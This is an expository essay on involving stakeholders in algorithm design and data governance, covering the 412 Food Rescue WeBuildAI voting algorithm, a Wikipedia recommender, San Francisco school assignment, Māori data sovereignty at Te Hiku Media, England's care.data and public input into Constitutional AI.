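The best-known attempt to reduce the designers' role took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that can use it. Employees called dispatchers chose where each donation went, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipients ended up with 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers work and spread the food more evenly. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing one with the people involved. Each participant built a small model of their own judgment, and the researchers combined the models by a vote.

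There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Apart from the employees, they had answered an email from the charity, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire had at least a bachelor's degree. Nobody took part as a client of the pantries, so the people who most depended on the algorithm's decisions had no model in the vote. The researchers reasoned that clients seldom know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf.

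The researchers also decided what the models could take into account. In an earlier study they had asked stakeholders what makes an allocation fair. From the answers they kept factors that came up often and for which they had reliable data. The final eight were:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
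- median household income there
- the poverty rate there
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation
- its total donations over the past three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

How quickly an organisation can hand out food had also come up, but it is not among the eight. The researchers left out each organisation's type and address because participants might have used them to guess the clients' race, gender or age. This precaution is reasonable, but it is also an example of designers deciding which of the participants' views may count.

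### How each person built a model

In the first session, a web application showed participants two imaginary organisations with randomly generated characteristics and asked which should get the donation. They answered 40 to 50 of these questions. A program then looked for the weights that best explained each person's choices. With every factor scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score that a person would give an organisation is

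score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

The program assumes that people are somewhat inconsistent but are likely to choose the organisation with the higher score, and more likely to do so when the gap between the scores is larger. An occasional odd answer therefore distorts the model only slightly.

In the second session, participants who wanted to elaborate on their models wrote a rule by assigning points to each factor. In the third, the researchers showed them both models without saying which was which, along with how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions. Across the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83 percent of the answers and the handwritten rules 78 percent. The best learned model matched 94 percent of its participant's answers, and the worst matched 56 percent, hardly better than chance. Of the 15 participants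 who reached this stage, ten chose their learned model and five chose their own rules.

### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, the program uses each person's model to rank the organisations that could take it. It combines the rankings using the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0.

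Suppose a donation could go to one of three organisations, called Far, Middle and Near, and only two factors matter. On the scale from 0 to 1, Far has a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel time of 0.7. Middle has 0.6 and 0.3, and Near has 0.2 and 0.1. A recipient organisation that gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −1 would score Far at

(3 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.7) = 1.7

Five voters with different weights might produce these scores and points:

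| Voter | Weights (poverty, travel) | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient organisation A | 3, −1 | 1.7 (2 points) | 1.5 (1 point) | 0.5 (0 points) |
| Recipient organisation B | 4, −1 | 2.5 (2 points) | 2.1 (1 point) | 0.7 (0 points) |
| Donor | 3, −2 | 1.0 (1 point) | 1.2 (2 points) | 0.4 (0 points) |
| Volunteer | 1, −3 | −1.3 (0 points) | −0.3 (1 point) | −0.1 (2 points) |
| Staff member | 2, −3 | −0.5 (0 points) | 0.3 (2 points) | 0.1 (1 point) |
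| **Total** | | **5 points** | **7 points** | **3 points** |

Middle wins. If the program had counted only first choices, Far and Middle would have tied with two each. The Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable, but it does not account for how strongly they feel. Organisation A barely prefers Far to Middle and much prefers Middle to Near, yet each of those steps is worth one point.

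If each recipient organisation's vote counts three times, because these organisations know most about hunger, Far gets 12 points from them and 1 from the donor, or 13 in total. Middle gets 6 from them and 5 from the others, or 11 in total. The food now goes to Far, although nobody has changed their mind. The weights given to the voters are therefore a value choice too.

Lee and colleagues left this choice to the participants, and all but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's employees 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Participants wanted employees to have the most votes because employees see the whole operation. The researchers split each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the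 eight recipient organisations had 3.

With those group weights, Middle would win in the example above with 157 points, followed by Near with 84 and Far with 59. The employees, whose past choices had produced the uneven distribution, received the largest share of the votes. A group that included pantry clients might have divided the votes differently.

### The test on past donations

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

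| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
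| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making the drives longer. The simulation checked that an organisation handled the type of food and was open, but not whether it would have accepted the delivery. In practice, dispatchers have to find one that will. On a busy day, according to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a donation might go to the first nonprofit that answers the phone. Some of the algorithm's advantage could therefore disappear in real use, when organisations miss calls.

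The test also does not show that participation caused the improvement. The researchers did not compare the algorithm with one they had written themselves using the same eight factors, which might have done as well. They did compare it with a program that picked eligible organisations at random. The random program spread donations more evenly than the participants' algorithm, with a Gini index of 32, but it could not favour poor neighbourhoods, which the participants had wanted to do.

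The Gini index measures how equally something is shared, whereas the researchers had defined equity as giving more to those in greater need. The researchers chose both the definition and the measures. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, find this typical of recommender systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Designers may ask users to try a design but seldom let them help decide what the trial should measure. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users and others affected should take part in the evaluation as well as the design.

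It is unclear whether dispatchers have ever used the algorithm for live donations. Lee and colleagues built it into the charity's existing software, where a dispatcher would see the top twelve organisations, with reasons, and make the final decision. They said their next step was to use it in the field. Food Rescue Hero, the technology platform that grew out of the charity, traces its work on choosing recipients to the partnership with Lee, but this does not establish that the voting system went into service. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a different AI tool that 412 Food Rescue does use. That tool has analysed volunteers' written feedback since May 2025 and has no part in deciding who gets the food.

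The organisation remains wary of leaving such decisions to software. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* points out that a dispatcher knows when a shelter is overwhelmed by people staying out of the rain, which none of the eight factors would capture.

### Priorities that shift along the way

Asking people to state their values in numbers also changed some of those values. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions after the second session to update their learned models.

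The form of the question also affected the answers. Thinking of her daily work, one of the charity's employees gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but she gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model based on the comparisons. The rules appealed to her as an ideal, but she judged travel time and the date of the last donation more important in practice. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule, although it predicted only 76 percent of his answers and his learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

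This makes it hard to say how accurate a model of someone's values is. The researchers tested both kinds of model on pairwise comparisons, the same format the learned models were built from. If a person's priorities differ when they think in terms of principles, a model can predict their comparisons very well and still miss what they would defend in a meeting. Letting participants see both models and choose was a sensible response. A team that used only one method might never notice that another would have produced different weights.

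Participants also learned from each other's models. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight. One employee concluded that the staff had been hearing mainly from those who complained. Everyone interviewed said that the open process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing the models, because its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

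### When designers do the interpreting

Lee and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one, in which designers listen to stakeholders and then make the trade-offs themselves. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) adapted value sensitive design to algorithms in five steps: learn what stakeholders value, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to work together, revise the algorithm in use, and evaluate whether it is accurate, whether people accept it and how it affects the community.

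The researchers tried the method on Wikipedia's WikiProjects, groups of volunteer editors who look after articles on a subject such as military history or medicine. Many were losing members, and the researchers wanted a program that would suggest new members. They posted questions on the projects' discussion pages, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers and of Wikipedia as a whole.

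The answers conflicted. Project organisers preferred editors with some experience, but Wikipedia was short of active editors and needed to keep its beginners. The designers had the program rank the two groups separately so that experienced editors would not push beginners off the list. Some organisers thought a shared interest was the best sign of a good match, while earlier research had found that personal ties to members helped too. The designers built two algorithms based on interests and two based on relationships.

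Organisers also objected to automatic invitations. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". So the program made suggestions, and organisers decided whom to invite. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) describes the general technique, called a value dam, in which designers drop an option if even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to it.

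The designers inferred the need for two separate rankings, which no stakeholder had asked for. Another team could have decided that organisers, who do the recruiting, should simply get the experienced editors they wanted. The two accounts of the project also differ on how organisers viewed personal connections. Zhu and colleagues quote an organiser who thought that contact with a project's members was "not enough to indicate interest" in its subject. Chen and Zhu, retelling the case a year later, list personal connections among the things that organisers valued.

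Unlike the food algorithm, this one had a live trial, which lasted six months. Of the 26 organisers who signed up, 16 actively used it. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, or about one for every four recommendations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the community accepted the tool, on the strength of favourable comments and survey responses, but give no acceptance rate. The organisers' ratings of the suggested editors were less enthusiastic:

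| How the algorithm chose editors | Average rating out of 5 | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Editing history similar to members' | 2.76 | 28% |
| Messages exchanged with members | 2.33 | 22% |
| Match with the project's broad topic | 2.36 | 16% |

These invitation rates appear to cover only the recommendations that organisers rated, which would explain why they are higher than the overall rate of one in four. The simplest algorithm did best and was also the closest to what organisers had said they wanted.

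The trial revealed an unstated requirement to exclude vandals. The first batch of suggestions included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism. Organisers noticed at once, and the designers added a filter. A survey beforehand would probably have missed this requirement, because most people would not think to mention it.

The designers ranked beginners separately because Wikipedia needs them, and organisers did invite beginners about as often as experienced editors (32 and 34 percent). But invited beginners were no more active afterwards than beginners who received no invitation. Experienced editors whom organisers invited reduced their work on the project's articles by 19 percent over the following week, while similar editors who received no invitation reduced theirs by 62 percent. That difference may reflect organisers' skill in picking the keenest candidates, since invitations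 that the researchers sent to randomly chosen editors had no measurable effect.

### "None of these"

Both projects asked people to judge options that others had defined. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that such options can leave out what people most want to say. They discuss the system San Francisco's school district used to assign children to schools, which is separate from the district's later work on start times.

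From 2011, families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked. An algorithm then assigned children to schools, following the rankings as far as space allowed. When a school had too many applicants, the algorithm gave priority to certain groups, such as younger siblings of current pupils, and broke ties by lottery. The district hoped for mixed classrooms and equal access to good schools, but segregation got worse and families found the system hard to use. In 2018 the school board voted to abandon it and design a new one.

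Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents, and they dispute three assumptions behind systems like this one. The first is that people already have settled preferences among the options. Parents in San Francisco spent a lot of time touring schools and asking friends, and well-off white parents described a strong preference among their peers for the same few schools. A list made this way partly reflects whom the parents know.

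The second assumption is that a ranking captures everything relevant. A family without a car might put a nearby school first because no bus goes to a better one, but their form would look the same as that of a family who loved the nearby school. Families also cannot use a ranking of existing schools to ask for new programs. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council, for example, wanted high-quality programs in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children would not have to leave their communities.

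The third assumption is that adding up individual preferences gives the best result for the group. San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their family's first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in schools with few resources.

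The objection also applies to the food algorithm. A pantry that has to turn down meat because it has no refrigerator cannot ask for a refrigerator by choosing between two imaginary recipients. Adding a "none of these" option would let people object, but not say what they want instead.

The comparison has limits. San Francisco's parents were applying for their own children, whereas the participants in Pittsburgh were setting a policy for everyone, which may encourage people to think beyond their own interests. Much of the trouble in San Francisco also came from unequal schools, which a better questionnaire would not have fixed. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can help to build trust where people have roughly equal power, and cite the work in Pittsburgh. Their case is strongest on which issues get raised. If the district hears from parents mainly through a form that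 lists schools, it will learn which school they want but very little about what is wrong with the schools.

### Deliberation as a reply

Robertson and Salehi suggest that parents could give weights to features of a school, such as its distance from home or its language programs, instead of ranking schools by name. Families could also have a say in the system's settings, such as which groups get priority. Robertson and Salehi recommend public deliberation to decide which features to include.

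Tools that show a proposal's effects, like the spreadsheet for San Francisco's start times, can inform the discussion. In 2014, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a plan to give local children priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulation showed that the plan would hinder equal access, and the district's policymakers rejected it. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have such tools too, and to be able to direct the analysis.

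A group can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. For example, a volunteer who is short of time and a donor who worries about food spoiling might both support a 30-minute limit on drives. This makes the team's task easier, because people only need to agree on what the system should do.

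Discussion also has drawbacks. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may suit the most powerful people present and neglect everyone else, including people not yet born. Parents who barely had time to rank schools are unlikely to have time for a series of evening meetings. And if a group agrees that need should count for more than distance, it must still decide how much more, which again means choosing weights.

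A team can use both methods. It could hold discussions to settle which options and factors belong in the system, collect each person's weights separately so that nobody dominates, and then bring the group back to see the combined results. The Pittsburgh researchers did a little of this when five participants spent an hour discussing the voting rule and who should have how many votes. Asking whether the charity needed an algorithm or more dispatchers would have required a much earlier discussion.

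### Newer methods for combining interests

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) try to make the combining step more general. Their proposed framework gives each stakeholder a reward function, a formula that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A predictive model estimates how likely each outcome is. The program then calculates each stakeholder's expected reward from each action and applies a rule for finding a compromise.

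The rules can disagree. Suppose a bank is considering a loan, and the expected rewards are:

| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the loan | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Grant a smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

One rule, maximin, selects the action under which the worst-off person gets the highest reward. This is the smaller loan, where the lowest reward is 0.5. Another, proportional fairness, in effect selects the action with the highest product of rewards. This is the full loan, because 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the smaller loan gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18.

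The framework compares several rules on past data instead of fixing one in advance. It scores each rule on measures such as accuracy, profit and equal treatment of different groups, then picks the one with the best weighted total. In tests on lending records and on data from a study of infant health, rules that served a single goal tended to do well on that goal and worse on the others. Rules that compromised between goals did better overall, and using a more accurate predictive model did not remove the difference.

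But Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves, rather than asking applicants, parents or regulators what they wanted. They relied on typical assumptions about each group, such as that a bank wants profit, and added random noise to imitate variety. They also assumed that everyone would state their preferences honestly. Their tests therefore show that the method can balance interests once someone has described them. The method also needs weights for the measures used to choose between compromise rules. A bank could consult its customers carefully about their rewards and then set those weights to favour profit.

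## How can communities govern data before a model is built?

The participants in Pittsburgh could give weights only to factors for which the researchers had reliable data. Before anyone chooses weights, someone has already decided what data to collect, how to categorize people, and who may reuse the records and for what purpose. Voting on the weights later can't add people who are missing from the data.

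New Zealand's 2018 census missed 16 percent of the population and nearly a third of Māori, according to Kukutai's *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024). The statistics office used other agencies' records to add many of the missing people. That improved the count, but health and education records, for example, contain only the information those agencies chose to collect.

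The categories used in a dataset matter as much as its coverage. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which two disability experts checked images that an AI service had generated from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability. They found higher rates of defects in images of people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. The reviewers could not have seen that difference if the prompts had used a single category, "disabled".

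### What individual consent leaves out

Organisations usually ask each person for consent to use their data. This works poorly when data about some people reveals something about others. Suppose 1,000 people speak a dialect, and 50 of them agree to record themselves for a speech recogniser. The finished recogniser can transcribe all 1,000, and a police force could run it on their phone calls. Nobody asked the other 950 for consent, and refusing would not have protected them.

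Kukutai argues that technology companies can link records and draw inferences about whole groups, and that individual rights do little to prevent this. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds in *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) that a single person can rarely bargain over terms. It suggests that deliberation could provide a kind of collective consent.

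A group decision shouldn't replace individual ones, though. If a tribal council approves a project, members who don't want to take part should still be able to keep their own recordings out of it.

### Who decides?

The Ada Lovelace Institute used more than 100 case studies to sort ways of involving people in data governance into five levels. Like Delgado and colleagues' four modes, these levels derive from Arnstein's ladder.

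| Level | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Find out how an organisation uses data | Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they use |
| Consult | Give opinions before the organisation decides | 1,000 people attended workshops on CityVerve, a network of sensors in Manchester |
| Involve | Study the evidence and give advice | Citizens' juries considered companies' use of health data |
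| Collaborate | Negotiate the terms | A pilot for a mental health databank planned to involve young people in India, South Africa and Britain in its design |
| Empower | Make the rules | Members of a Spanish cooperative set the conditions for using their health data |

The upper levels usually need an institution that can hold data and make decisions about it. In a data trust, a trustee does this and has a duty to act in the interests of the people the data concerns, who do not make the decisions themselves. Choksi and colleagues note a legal obstacle in Europe, where people cannot transfer some of their rights over data, such as the right to have it erased, to a trustee.

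A data trust can also be proposed too late to reassure the public. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a civic data trust for the waterfront district it wanted to develop in Toronto. The proposal did not reassure the public, and the company abandoned the project in 2020. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge, should have asked residents what they expected before it partnered with the company.

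In a data cooperative, members pool their data and make the rules together. Members of the public founded Salus Coop in Barcelona in 2017 to share health data with researchers, and collectively wrote a licence for its use. Projects must concern health, a public or non-profit body must lead them, and the results must be free to read. Researchers receive only anonymised data, and members can withdraw theirs at any time.

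A cooperative can still concentrate authority in its board. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) proposes a data cooperative for rural areas that would build on cooperatives already running local internet networks. The board, with data experts added, would decide who may contribute and how to settle disputes. Members would have a say through meetings and feedback, but their influence would depend largely on how they choose the board.

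A data commons is a shared resource with rules for its use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes it from data that is merely open. Anyone could download LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, but it had no system for monitoring use or penalising abuse, and people still dispute whether its makers had consent. The paper contrasts it with Common Voice, a governed commons in which volunteers record speech in many languages.

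The last mechanism is to review each request for access and decide whether to release the data, which a trust, a cooperative or a commons can also do. UK Biobank holds samples and health records from 500,000 volunteers, and researchers from universities and companies apply to use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute classes this as collaboration, which seems to overstate the volunteers' role, because they can withdraw but do not decide who gets access.

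*Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) proposes a dataset on the values of Black communities. Applicants would have to state their purpose, their safeguards and the benefit to the community, and the researchers who create the dataset would control its release. This would become community review only if people from the community could reject an application.

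### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. For Māori, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), it means requiring anyone who uses their data to follow Māori law. Kukutai traces the claim partly to the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures. Many Māori now consider data a taonga.

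In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out four principles to put this claim into practice. *IKTRACE* (2026) lists them as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics (CARE). Collective benefit means that Indigenous communities should gain from the use of their data, and authority to control means that they should be able to make decisions about it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data have to show how they support the community. Ethics means putting the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous people first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

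CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not specify who should benefit from it or who may refuse to share it. An archive can follow both by listing a recording in a public catalogue and releasing it only with the community's permission.

Data sovereignty also includes access to data. Kukutai reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used the Te Whata platform to see Māori vaccination rates and direct their outreach to particular neighbourhoods. The tribes decided how to use the data, which came from government agencies. The trust behind Te Whata is now planning a storage network for Māori organisations (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*).

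### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media is a charity in New Zealand's far north that belongs to five iwi, or tribes. It began in 1990 as a radio station broadcasting in Māori, a language that the government had suppressed for decades. The charity's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), traces its digital work to a meeting on 30 May 2013, where elders and other native speakers resolved that its purpose was to pass on the living language, especially the form spoken in the region. The community had therefore decided the technology's purpose about five years before anyone began building it.

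The station put its archive online in 2014 so that the 84 percent of tribal members who had moved away could use it. Staff later started transcribing interviews with elders, but the work was laborious and there were thousands of hours of recordings. In 2018 they won funding to teach computers to recognise Māori speech.

Te Hiku's staff went to the elders first, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They explained the project and asked the elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud, because the archive held speech like theirs. The program also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases.

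Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of these recordings, not their owner. It wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship. Under the licence, any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from, and Māori custom governs how the data is used. Te Hiku does not release the data openly. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data, so openness would mainly help people who already have those resources. According to *IKTRACE*, Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted to buy recordings.

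Outside developers who want to use Te Hiku's speech tools in their own software must sign the licence as a legally binding contract, Kukutai explains. They may not use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text or speech.

Other organisations have opened their archives on similar terms. In December 2023 the public broadcaster RNZ signed an agreement with Te Hiku about using its old recordings. Ngā Taonga, the archive that looks after them, then held an online meeting and individual conversations with people and iwi. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) gives the conditions that followed. Nobody may make money from the access, and Te Hiku may use only material that has already been broadcast, for agreed purposes. There must also be a review of whether the tools have become better at handling dialects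 and transcribing names no longer in use.

That last condition makes a community's concerns part of the evaluation, which Ekstrand and colleagues found to be rare in recommender systems. A general accuracy score could rise while the program still got ancestors' names wrong.

The recogniser is now 92 percent accurate on Māori and 82 percent accurate on speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, as it explains in *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project to help other small language communities build speech tools, is nearing the end of a seven-year state grant that began in 2020. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Mangai Paho's vision for Maori news* reported in June that the tribal radio network, chaired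 by Te Hiku's chief executive, had considered going to court over a possible loss of government funding.

The licence also binds only those who sign it, and a company can gather Māori speech from the open web without signing. Te Hiku has published a critique of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, as a case of colonisation, but its licence gives it no obvious way to stop such a system. The restrictions therefore fall mainly on developers who ask for permission.

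### What communities change in a dataset

In a second Māori project, participation is changing who controls a model. Te Taka Keegan, a university researcher, worked on a synthetic Māori voice linked to a speaker called Katipa. Keegan has held off releasing it and is discussing with Katipa's three iwi how they could become its guardians. In Keegan's view, Katipa's agreement was not enough, because "guardianship of this needs to sit with" the iwi. A New Zealand company has donated a year of hosting and computing, but it is unclear who will pay after that.

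The disability organisations in *Terms of Care* changed both the content of their datasets and the terms of use. Three organisations, representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments, each assembled 400 annotated photographs as examples of good representation for image generators. They had reason to worry about misuse, since people have used AI to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content.

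Choksi and colleagues interviewed the three project leads, two of whom had the relevant disability, and then held a webinar on copyright. The organisations started from Creative Commons, which offers standard licences with clauses such as "credit the author" or "no commercial use". These licences have no clause against, for example, making people with dwarfism look ridiculous. The organisations adapted the standard clauses and added their own, including limits for particular industries and a commitment to respectful portrayal.

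But the funding contract had already called for each organisation to release its finished dataset openly. The organisations could set the terms, but keeping the photographs private would have meant departing from the agreement. They also doubted that they could monitor how others used the pictures. A small charity is unlikely to find out which datasets were used to train a commercial image generator, let alone sue its maker.

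Contributors may care about pay as well as permission. Tattle, a civic technology organisation, has built a lexicon of slurs for work on online abuse and a set of safety tests for language models. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) draws on the eight months its lead researcher spent with Tattle and on 12 interviews with contributors and staff. The research aimed to help Tattle write principles on how to compensate contributors and who should govern the datasets, two questions that consent forms usually leave out.

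### England's care.data programme

In 2013 NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, prepared to copy information from family doctors' records into a national database for planning and research. The programme, called care.data, would include patients unless they opted out. Officials had decided on this rule, what data to collect and who could apply for it before leaflets went out to households in January 2014. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, and many people worried about companies getting hold of medical records. NHS England paused the programme that February, and the government closed it in 2016.

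The leaflet told people about a nearly finished design, so they could accept it or opt out, but not suggest a different one. Someone who supported cancer research but did not want insurers to see the data had no way to say so. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts the backlash among the scandals that damaged public trust in data sharing. It notes that the opt-out was disputed again in 2021, when the health service proposed another central collection of family doctors' data.

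In a public dialogue held by England's National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data, members of the public discussed how to judge whether a use of health data is for the public benefit. The Guardian published the results in 2021 and drew on them for official guidance in December 2022. Participants helped to write a test that applies to many future requests, whereas care.data had presented the public with one scheme. The dialogue clearly influenced the guidance, but organisations that hold data still apply the test themselves, and it is harder to show that the test has changed the outcome of any request.

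Denmark once had a more direct route, though it covered technology in general, not health data. Until parliament abolished it in 2011, the Danish Board of Technology had a statutory duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technologies, and its citizen panels reported to parliament. Panels on food irradiation and genetic modification recommended against government funding for these technologies, and parliament endorsed both recommendations, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

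### Does community control hold up research?

Community control takes time and can keep data from people who would do good with it. *COACT*, a guide by Petti, Claus and colleagues to building language technology with communities, accepts that meaningful participation can be slow and costly. Te Hiku warns in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team can't answer every request, and it puts Indigenous communities first. Salus Coop's rules would stop a drug company from leading a project, even if the cooperative's members needed that research for their illnesses.

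The best example for critics of members' votes is UK Biobank, whose volunteers have no vote on access to its data. During the pandemic, it added coronavirus test results to its records, and 20,000 contributors gave blood samples for research. A members' vote on each step would probably have slowed this work.

Ignoring people can also delay a project. Care.data ran for about three years and never produced its national database. This is a reason to consult people early, but it does not show that they need control.

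A better argument for community control is that it makes available some data that would otherwise be withheld. According to Te Hiku's history, Indigenous people often withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation, sometimes even from their own relatives. RNZ had never opened its archive for developing AI tools before it worked with Te Hiku, and it cited Te Hiku's stance on data sovereignty as a reason for the collaboration. It is less clear that Te Hiku's restrictions on data use explain why 2,500 volunteers read phrases for it, since they might have done the same for any popular project to save the language.

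UK Biobank's looser arrangement also has a weakness. Minorities tend to be underrepresented in biobanks, partly because they trust researchers less, so the findings may serve them badly. Giving them more control might persuade more of them to join, but a seat on a committee would not help anyone who lacks the time or money to take part.

There is little systematic evidence on how these bodies perform. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute found few studies of whether they work, and no pilot that had successfully built public deliberation into the governance of a data-sharing partnership. Its case studies show that cooperatives and community licences are possible, but do not measure how much research they enable or prevent. The institute thinks openness and consultation may be enough, without more intensive participation, where a use of data already has strong public support.

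### Data in humanitarian emergencies

Aid agencies have the strongest case for speed, but the people they help have unusually little power to refuse. A refugee who depends on an agency for food may not feel free to refuse to sign its consent form. IIED's *Data justice for refugees* reports that in Jordan, agencies and governments collect data on refugees for purposes very different from the refugees' own, then use it to decide what help the refugees get.

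An article in Alternatives Humanitaires draws on 12 interviews and two online workshops held in February and March 2026, with participants from several continents. It concludes that communities seldom take part in decisions about using technology in aid work, despite the sector's growing list of commitments. Twelve interviews can't establish how often communities take part, but the interviewees were well placed to know of good examples and named only a few.

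*Signals of Demand* (2025) reports that the GovLab, a research centre in New York, received 173 proposals for a competition on data commons for local decisions and humanitarian work. One winner, the Malawi Voice Data Commons, will collect speech so that rural Malawians can report floods or violence in their own languages. NYU Steinhardt, the school behind the project, says local communities will control how the project collects and uses their voices. The $100,000 prize pays for a pilot, and accounts of the pilot so far describe only plans.

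EEPA's *The Humanitarian Data Space* (2026) presents a system that leaves data on local servers, under local ownership, and lets organisations in different places connect their records. The local owner might be a clinic or a ministry, however, and refugees may have no more say over a ministry's server than over a foreign one. In Kenya, organisations led by refugee women have helped design how agencies collect data on climate and displacement. An article for the Humanitarian Practice Network uses such examples to argue that their involvement improves the targeting of aid, but it does not compare the results with aid planned without such organisations.

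Communities could agree on most of the rules before an emergency. Villagers in Malawi can decide in the dry season who may hear a flood report, how long to keep the recording and whether anyone may train another model on it. During a flood, the rescue service can then use the data immediately, and only a new use would need another decision.

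## Can the public shape a general-purpose AI model?

The villagers in Malawi can set rules for flood reports because they know what the recordings are for. Developers of general-purpose AI do not know all the uses in advance. They train a foundation model, a large model that learns from vast amounts of text or images and is not built for any one task, and other organisations adapt it later. A clinic might use it to write up appointments, and a bank to look for fraud. The clinic's patients have a stake in how well the model handles their accents, but the developer could not have known which patients to consult when it trained the model.

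It is unclear whose values should count and what "early" means. A patient whose clinic is considering a finished model is too late to influence how the model is built, but can still influence the clinic's decision about using it. When the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for input, they asked how a model should respond to people, not whether to build it or what data to train it on.

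### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a "constitution", a list of principles in plain English. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Developers then train the model on many such choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the crowdworker ratings that developers also use in training. Members of the public can also write principles.

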